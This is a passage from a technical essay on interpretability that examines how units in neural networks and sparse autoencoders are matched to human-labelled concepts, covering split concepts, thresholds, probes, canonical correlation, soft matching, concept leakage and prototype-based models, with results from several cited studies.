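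The accepted pairs had costs of up to 0.0049, almost twice the threshold. This would make sense if each group had its own dummy, because leaving two groups unmatched would then cost 2 × 0.0025 = 0.0050. Any pair below that would be worth keeping.

The threshold is also too loose for small groups, which can have as few as 50 tokens. If two groups of that size share no tokens, and every token is either fully in or fully outside each group, their cost is only about 0.001, because nearly all tokens are outside both groups. The matching could therefore accept them as a pair. A fixed cost threshold is hard to interpret unless the cost accounts for group size.

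### One concept, two units

Extra units can also split a concept between them. Suppose 20% of the images in a collection show a dog, and two units each fire on a different half of the dog images and on nothing else. Each unit fires on 10% of all images, so its correlation with "dog" is

(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.10) / (√(0.20 × 0.80) × √(0.10 × 0.90)) = 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.667.

The sum of the two units is 1 for every dog image and 0 for every other image, so it has a correlation of 1 with "dog". But the matching can pair only one unit with "dog", and because the two tie, it picks one arbitrarily and leaves the other unmatched. Anyone who uses the matched unit to find dogs will miss half of them.

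More generally, if a concept occurs in a share p of the examples and r units split those examples equally, each unit's correlation with the concept is √((1 − p)/(r − p)). For dogs, the correlation falls to 0.29 with ten units, although the units together still identify every dog.

The leftover unit can also get the wrong name. Suppose the annotations include "pet", which is true for the dog images and for another 10% of images, which show cats, and no unit detects cats or pets. Each dog unit has a correlation of 0.51 with "pet". The matching then labels one unit "dog" and the other "pet", although both detect only dogs.

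A threshold of 0.6 would fix this by leaving "pet" unmatched. A threshold of 0.7 would leave "dog" unmatched too, as if the model had no representation of dogs. We can't tell from the matching scores alone whether a low-scoring concept is missing or split across several units.

### Sparse autoencoders

This problem matters most for sparse autoencoders, which are now a common tool for finding concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations z as a small number of active units from a large set. In a basic version, the units and the reconstruction are

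c = ReLU(W z + b) and ẑ = D c + d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training makes ẑ as close to z as possible while keeping most of the units at 0. Some versions penalise large unit values. Others keep only a fixed number of units, such as the 32 with the highest values.

The preference for few active units can encourage splitting. If a model distinguishes breeds of dog, the autoencoder could represent a poodle with two active units, one for dogs in general and one for poodles. But it needs only one active unit if it has a separate unit for every breed and no general dog unit.

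Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model uses, which makes it hard to check what the units represent. So researchers generate texts with known properties or use collections in which people have labelled a few. A study may have two known concepts and thousands of units. A unit with no match may be useless, or it may represent something nobody labelled.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses an artificial grammar to generate sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using 382,459 sentences, and tested them on another 1,007. They turned each value of each concept into a yes-or-no variable, 11 in total, and looked for the unit that correlated best with each.

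Under this rule, one unit can match both values of a two-valued concept. A sentence is passive exactly when it isn't active, so a unit has the same absolute correlation with both. Hungarian matching on the 11 variables would require a second unit for the same distinction.

The correlations were far from perfect. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, did better than the sparse autoencoders unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Yet simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from all the units together, so the information was still there. Most units were also sensitive to only one concept. The researchers attribute the low scores to splitting, because adding units generally helped up to about ten per concept. If ten units divided the passive sentences equally, and half of all sentences were passive, each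 unit would have a correlation of only 0.23 with the passive voice.

They also tested whether they could control a concept by steering its best unit, which means changing the unit's value and feeding the altered activations back into the language model. Steering one unit often changed several concepts, even though the correlations had suggested that the unit was specific to one. So even steering a correctly named unit may not be a reliable way to change only the concept it is named for.

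### Learning from differences between texts

A different kind of training might produce units that are easier to match. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the difference between the activations for two texts. They assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = A c, so any concept that is the same in both texts cancels out. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three properties but share a shape and an object, so the autoencoder has to represent only three changes.

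Sparsity then favours separate concepts over mixtures. Suppose one-third of the pairs differ only in language, one-third only in gender, and one-third in both. If one unit represents language and another represents gender, an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 units are active per pair. If the two units instead represent the sum and the difference of the two changes, both are active for almost every pair. The researchers prove that, under further conditions, the sparsest solution with perfect reconstruction recovers every changing concept up to order and scale. One condition is that no two concepts always change together. The proof also assumes exactly as many units as changing concepts.

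In their main experiments, however, they used as many units as the activations have dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. They computed the MCC with one-to-one matching. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Data | Shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (English to French) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
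| French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. The first four datasets consist of word pairs. In the fourth, each pair switches between English and either French or German.

These tests provide little evidence about matching many concepts at once. The first two datasets have one known concept each, so the matching just picks the best unit. The word datasets have only about 100 to 200 examples, so with 2,304 units, the best correlation by chance would be around 0.3 to 0.4. The scores on the word pairs are well above that, but small differences between methods are harder to judge.

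The shift autoencoder's largest advantage also depends on the language model. On the French and German pairs, it scored 0.90 against GemmaScope's 0.58. With Pythia-70M, it scored 0.71, and an ordinary autoencoder trained on a large body of text scored 0.70. For sycophancy in Pythia, the ordinary autoencoder scored higher, 0.49 against 0.43.

In a separate test, Joshi and colleagues compared shift autoencoders that had exactly as many units as known concepts with larger ones:

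| Data | As many units as concepts | More units than concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Language and gender | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| French and German | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Truthfulness | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The larger autoencoders had lower MCCs but were better for steering, because the altered activations were closer to those of a text in which only the intended concept had changed. The researchers say it's unclear whether the lower scores mean that the units mix more concepts. Each concept may instead be split across several units, since the MCC counts only one unit per concept. Measuring how many units it takes to predict each concept, as in the experiment with generated sentences, could help distinguish these explanations.

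### Using a concept bottleneck model as the reference

For images, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with a concept bottleneck model trained on annotated concepts. It treats the bottleneck model as a partial reference, meaning that a good autoencoder should be able to recover the bottleneck model's concepts but may also find many others. Because the bottleneck model is itself trained, a mismatch could come from its errors rather than the autoencoder's.

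They linked each autoencoder unit to the bottleneck concept it correlated with most, so several units could share a concept, unlike in one-to-one matching. For each image, they then compared the concepts linked to the 20 most active units with the 20 most active concepts in the bottleneck model. The F1 score below measures this overlap. R² measures how well all the units together predict the bottleneck concepts, and alignment is an average correlation between units and concepts. The images came from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of annotated bird photographs, and the activations came from ResNet-50, an image network.

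| Images | Autoencoder | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Birds | Random | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

On the bird photographs, the trained autoencoder's units together predicted the concepts almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96, but translating units into concepts one at a time gave very little overlap. An untrained autoencoder with random weights reached 0.85, so much of that score doesn't depend on training. With so many units, a regression can find combinations that predict the concepts even if no unit has learned one.

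The low alignment scores are also hard to interpret. They are averages over all the units, so every unit that represents something outside the annotations lowers them. Rocchi and colleagues also describe a version that averages each unit's correlations with its 20 closest concepts. If the scores in the table use this version, a unit that matched one concept perfectly and had no correlation with the others would score 1/20 = 0.05.

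They also varied the number of units. Larger autoencoders had a higher R², but their F1 and alignment fell slightly. We would expect this if the extra units split concepts, because the group would contain more information about the concepts while each unit would be a poorer match. On these two datasets, they found the best compromise at about twice as many units as activation dimensions.

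## What can be used when one-to-one matching fails?

The alternative to one-to-one matching depends on why the matching failed. If a model splits a concept between several units, we can give all of those units the same name. If the units mix concepts, we can train a second model to separate them. If the model gives two concept values the same output, we can't separate them afterwards, so we have to fix the problem during training.

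Any method that starts from a finished model translates the model's units into human concepts. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) proposes conditions for a good translation. A translated term should apply to the same objects as the original, as "noir" and "black" do. A person who reasons from the translated inputs should also reach the same answer as they would get by running the model and translating its output. If the matching names the parity model's odd symbol "7", the translation fails the first condition, because the symbol also applies to 1s, 3s, 5s and 9s.

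### Several units for one concept

When several units split one concept, the simplest solution is many-to-one assignment, which gives each unit the name of the concept it correlates with most, or no name if its highest correlation is below a threshold. In the example with two units that each fire on half of the dog images, both are named "dog", whereas one-to-one matching named one of them "pet". The rule "there is a dog if either unit fires" is right for every image, and finding the names takes a single pass through the similarity matrix.

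This reduces readability only a little, since each unit still has one name, but it makes corrections harder. To remove a dog that the model wrongly detected, a user has to check both units, and to add one that it missed, the user has to decide which unit to switch on.

Many-to-one scores are also easier to inflate. If a classifier gave each of 100 test images its own symbol, naming every symbol after its most common digit would give 100% accuracy. Choosing the names using separate images avoids this.

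*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes a related problem. Two networks have three units each, and no unit in one correlates with any unit in the other. A third network has six units, which copy all the units of the first two. If each unit in a small network is matched to its best partner in the large one, both small networks have a similarity of 1 to the large network, although their similarity to each other is 0. Under this rule, a network with many units tends to look similar to every other network.

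Their alternative, soft matching, spreads weight over pairs. They built it to compare networks, but the same calculation works for k concepts and m units. It chooses non-negative weights P(i, j) to maximise

Σ P(i, j) · S(i, j),

where the weights of each concept add up to 1/k and the weights of each unit add up to 1/m. This is an optimal transport problem. Each concept is like a warehouse with 1/k of the goods, each unit is like a shop that needs 1/m of them, and the similarity is the profit from a delivery.

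When there are as many concepts as units, some one-to-one matching always reaches the best total, and the soft score is the average correlation of its pairs. Soft matching is therefore useful only when the numbers differ. For example, if "dog" and "indoors" are each split between two of four units, each concept's weight is spread over its own two units, and all four units are named correctly. But if three units share "dog" and only one represents "indoors", each concept must still receive two units' worth of weight, so some of the weight from the dog units goes to "indoors".

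The soft score also penalises a model for representing concepts that nobody annotated. Suppose three independent concepts each have a perfect unit, and three more units represent something else. Only half of each concept's weight can go to its own unit, so the score is 0.5. This penalty makes sense for comparing whole networks, but it makes the score a misleading measure of whether a model has learned the three concepts. Khosla and Williams suggest that their method could help measure disentanglement, but they don't test this.

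They also mention a variant that rewards spreading the weight, but leave it to future work. This variant could help detect ties. For the two factors rotated by 45 degrees, it would give all four pairs the same weight instead of picking one of the two tied pairings.

### Probes for mixed units

When each unit mixes several concepts, sharing names doesn't help. A common solution is a probe that predicts each concept from all the units together. For the rotated factors, a linear probe learns

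z₁ = 0.71 u₁ + 0.71 u₂ and z₂ = 0.71 u₁ − 0.71 u₂,

which undoes the rotation.

Neither u₁ nor u₂ has a name, so we need the probe to interpret them. If the inference layer is also linear, we can translate its weights into weights on the concepts. Suppose it computes the score for a label as 3u₁ + u₂. This is 2.83 z₁ + 1.41 z₂, so the first concept counts twice as much as the second, which isn't visible from the weights 3 and 1. The translation is complete only if the annotated concepts account for everything in the units. With three annotated concepts and 50 units, most of the layer would remain unexplained.

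Some lossless codes need a more flexible probe than a linear one. In the model that outputs C₁ = (G₁ + G₂) mod 10 and C₂ = G₂, the outputs (0, 0) and (5, 5) both mean that the left digit is 0, while (0, 5) and (5, 0) both mean that it is 5. A linear probe adds up a separate score for each output, and no such sum can distinguish these two groups. A lookup table can, but the user then has to consult it to understand any output.

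A flexible probe may also compute the concept itself, when we wanted to know whether the model had already done so. For example, a good enough network can learn to read digits from raw pixels, but this doesn't mean that any pixel represents a digit. A high probe score shows that the information is present, and the simpler the probe, the more we can learn from the score about how the model has organised that information.

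Khosla and Williams saw a possible case of this when they compared four image networks with brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 pictures. Regression from all the units gave a similar ranking for every combination of network and visual pathway in the brain. Soft matching showed clearer differences, with the best fit between convolutional networks and the pathway that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. They conclude that regression may be too permissive. But there was no known right answer to check against, and they favour the soft matching result partly because it fits what they expected.

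### Canonical correlation before matching

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes linear mixing by finding the weighted sum of the concepts and the weighted sum of the units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the previous ones. Researchers call the mean correlation after CCA the weak MCC.

The weak MCC is 1 for the rotated factors, but it still falls when information is lost. For example, if one unit outputs z₁ + z₂ and the other outputs noise, the two correlations are 1 and 0, so the weak MCC is 0.5.

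There are good reasons to ignore linear mixing when training can't rule it out. Pacchiardi and Dutta use a model in which the probability of data x, given parameters θ, is proportional to

exp(η(θ) · f(x)),

where neural networks compute the vectors η and f. If we replace f with Af for some invertible matrix A, and η with (Aᵀ)⁻¹η, the product stays the same, and so do all the probabilities. In general, then, no amount of data can determine f more precisely than up to a linear map, unless the design of the networks adds further restrictions. The ordinary MCC would penalise the model for this ambiguity.

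A high weak MCC isn't enough to label any single unit with a concept. The weighted sums of concepts can be mixtures such as "twice the bone spurs minus the joint space", which means even less to a radiologist than a probe for bone spurs. CCA and linear probes also need testing on new examples, because with 2,304 units and 200 annotated examples, a weighted sum of the units can reproduce any annotations exactly, even random ones.

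Ignoring rotations can also hide real structure. Many units in the first layer of AlexNet, an image network, detect edges with a particular orientation. When Khosla and Williams rotated this layer at random, the edge detectors largely disappeared. CCA treats the two versions as equivalent, while soft matching distinguishes them. Khosla and Williams also found that units in separately trained networks correspond better to each other than to rotated versions, even in deep layers and between different network designs. One possible reason is that functions like ReLU act on each unit separately, which may favour some directions over others. Even so, they point out that most hidden units have no meaning people can recognise.

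### Objects that change places

Some models divide an image into objects and represent each one in its own group of units, called a slot. The order of the slots is arbitrary and can change from image to image. If a cube is in slot 1 in one image and in slot 3 in the next, no fixed pairing of units with concepts is right for both. An ordinary probe fails too, because it works only if each object stays in the same slot.

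Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, finds the probe and the order of the slots together. For each image j, let vⱼ be the true properties of its objects and zⱼ the contents of its slots. The method looks for a predictor f and an order πⱼ for each image that minimise

Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − f(πⱼ(zⱼ))‖².

It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the predictor with the slots in their current order.
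2. For each image, try every order of the slots and keep the one with the smallest prediction error.

After several rounds, a final predictor shows how much each unit contributes to each property. Five slots have 120 possible orders, so trying them all is feasible. With more slots, the predictor could predict each object from a single slot. The error would then be a sum over object-slot pairs, so the Hungarian algorithm could find the best order for each image.

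Dang-Nhu tested the method on images of simple coloured shapes. He compared the slot orders it produced with those from a visual method, which matches the region each slot draws to the true outline of an object. The two methods gave the same order for 62% of the images, against 0.83% expected by chance. On average, they placed 1.08 of the five slots differently, against 4 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the visual method, which depends on how sharply the model draws its regions.

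The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and Dang-Nhu notes that it needs a good starting point. It also uses the true properties to order the slots, so it can't order them for a new image without annotations. The structure within the slots can carry over to new images. If unit 4 of every slot represents colour, a user can read the colour of each object without knowing which slot will contain which object.

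### Leaks between named units

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues developed two scores for concept leakage, which can affect even correctly named units. If the model learned without concept labels, they first have to pair its units with concepts. For every concept and unit, they train a small network to predict the concept from that unit alone. They then use greedy matching to pair units with concepts based on how well these networks predict.

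A small network can detect relationships that correlation misses, such as a unit that is high for both extremes of a concept. But greedy matching can miss the best assignment, as it did in the knee example. Since the method already scores every pair, one could feed the same scores to the Hungarian algorithm with almost no extra computation. Scoring takes longer because 20 concepts and 50 units require 1,000 small networks.

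Their first score, oracle impurity, measures each prediction by its AUC, the probability that the network rates a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compare A(i, j), the AUC for predicting concept j from unit i, with A*(i, j), the AUC for predicting it from the true value of concept i:

impurity = (2/k) · √( Σ (A(i, j) − A*(i, j))² ).

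Suppose there are two independent concepts, and unit 1 predicts both perfectly while unit 2 predicts only concept 2. The AUC for predicting concept 2 from unit 1 is then 1 instead of 0.5, and the other three AUCs are as they should be, so the impurity is 0.5.

The impurity score depends on what the small networks can extract. In the test where every unit encoded all five concepts, perfect predictions would have given an impurity of about 75%, but the measured value was 22.6%. The hidden information was in intervals only 0.003 wide, which was probably too fine for the small networks to resolve fully. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of purity than a high score is of impurity.

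The second score, niche impurity, measures information about a concept that is spread over several units. It is computed by removing all units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, predicting the concept from the rest, and averaging the AUC over many thresholds and all concepts. In the same test, it rose only from 66% for the clean units to 72%. The 66% was already well above 50%, partly because the concepts themselves were correlated.

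Leakage can make a model unreliable even when it predicts concepts accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on images whose background colour matched the class in 75% of cases. On images without these colours, its concept accuracy stayed high but its label accuracy fell. The model also had higher impurity than one trained on the original images. The researchers suspect that the concept units had also encoded the background colour and that the inference layer relied on it.

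### Names from the start

The other option is to set each concept's meaning during training, so no matching is needed. Ordinary concept labels do this, but they don't establish what the model uses to predict a concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to example images that a person can inspect.

One prototype-based model splits an image into parts, such as the two digits in a pair. It compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, picks the most similar one, and assigns that prototype's concepts to the part. If the closest prototype is a picture of a 3 with the concept "digit is 3", the model reports a 3. A table lists all the prototypes with their concepts, so a user can see every prototype that counts as a 3.

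Two steps make each picture accurately show its prototype. The model converts each prototype to an image and back before using it, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture doesn't show. Halfway through training, the method replaces every prototype with the most similar real image part. The model also passes only yes-or-no concepts to the inference layer, which limits leakage.

The accuracy is close to that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model:

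| Images | Concepts, bottleneck | Concepts, prototypes | Labels, bottleneck | Labels, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Faces | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Birds | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

The table of prototypes also makes mistakes easier to repair. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on digits with some wrong concept labels, so it learned some wrong prototypes, such as a picture of one digit with the name of another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the same mistakes would be spread through the network's weights.

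The method needs concept labels for the training data, either from people or from a model that processes images and text. It usually needs a way to cut out the relevant parts of each image, too. For the digits and faces, the researchers used outlines that came with the data, and for the birds they treated the whole image as one part. Using more prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more pictures to check.

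Galván-López and colleagues' method needs the correct rule but only one labelled image per concept. To find out which components matter, they tested it on small sudoku boards, where the full method read 98.6% of the digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 90.0% without the prototypes and to 73.0% when the method was limited to one possible solution per board instead of many. The second drop is larger, although they call the loss of the prototypes the most damaging change. The method's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the rule and the search for solutions.

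### Translating afterwards or labelling beforehand

Matching after training leaves the model and its label accuracy unchanged, and it works even when retraining is impractical or impossible. If the correspondence is exact, a handful of annotated examples can be enough. A mistake in the annotations affects only the names, which are easy to correct. Researchers can also repeat the matching with a different list of concepts, whereas a model trained on ten clinical variables would need new training for an eleventh. When the failure is lossless, a probe extends these advantages to models that one-to-one matching can't handle, but it adds a translation step.

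None of these methods can separate concepts that the network has merged. If a 3 and a 7 share a symbol, a probe on an earlier layer might still tell them apart. But the inference layer never receives that distinction, so an explanation that mentioned the 3 would describe something that played no part in the decision. Only further training can add the distinction to the concepts.

Training with concept labels does not always produce purer units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept whitening, which uses such labels, produced units at least as impure as those of some methods that use no labels.

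For an existing model, it makes sense to start with methods that don't require retraining and use their results to decide whether to retrain. If matching fails but a simple probe predicts the concepts well on new examples, the model's representation contains the information, and a translation may be enough. If the probe also fails, the concepts may have merged, or the probe may be too simple or have too few examples. Checking which true values share an output can help distinguish these cases. With discrete outputs, a confusion matrix shows this directly. If 3s and 7s always produce the same symbol, new annotations are better used to retrain the model.
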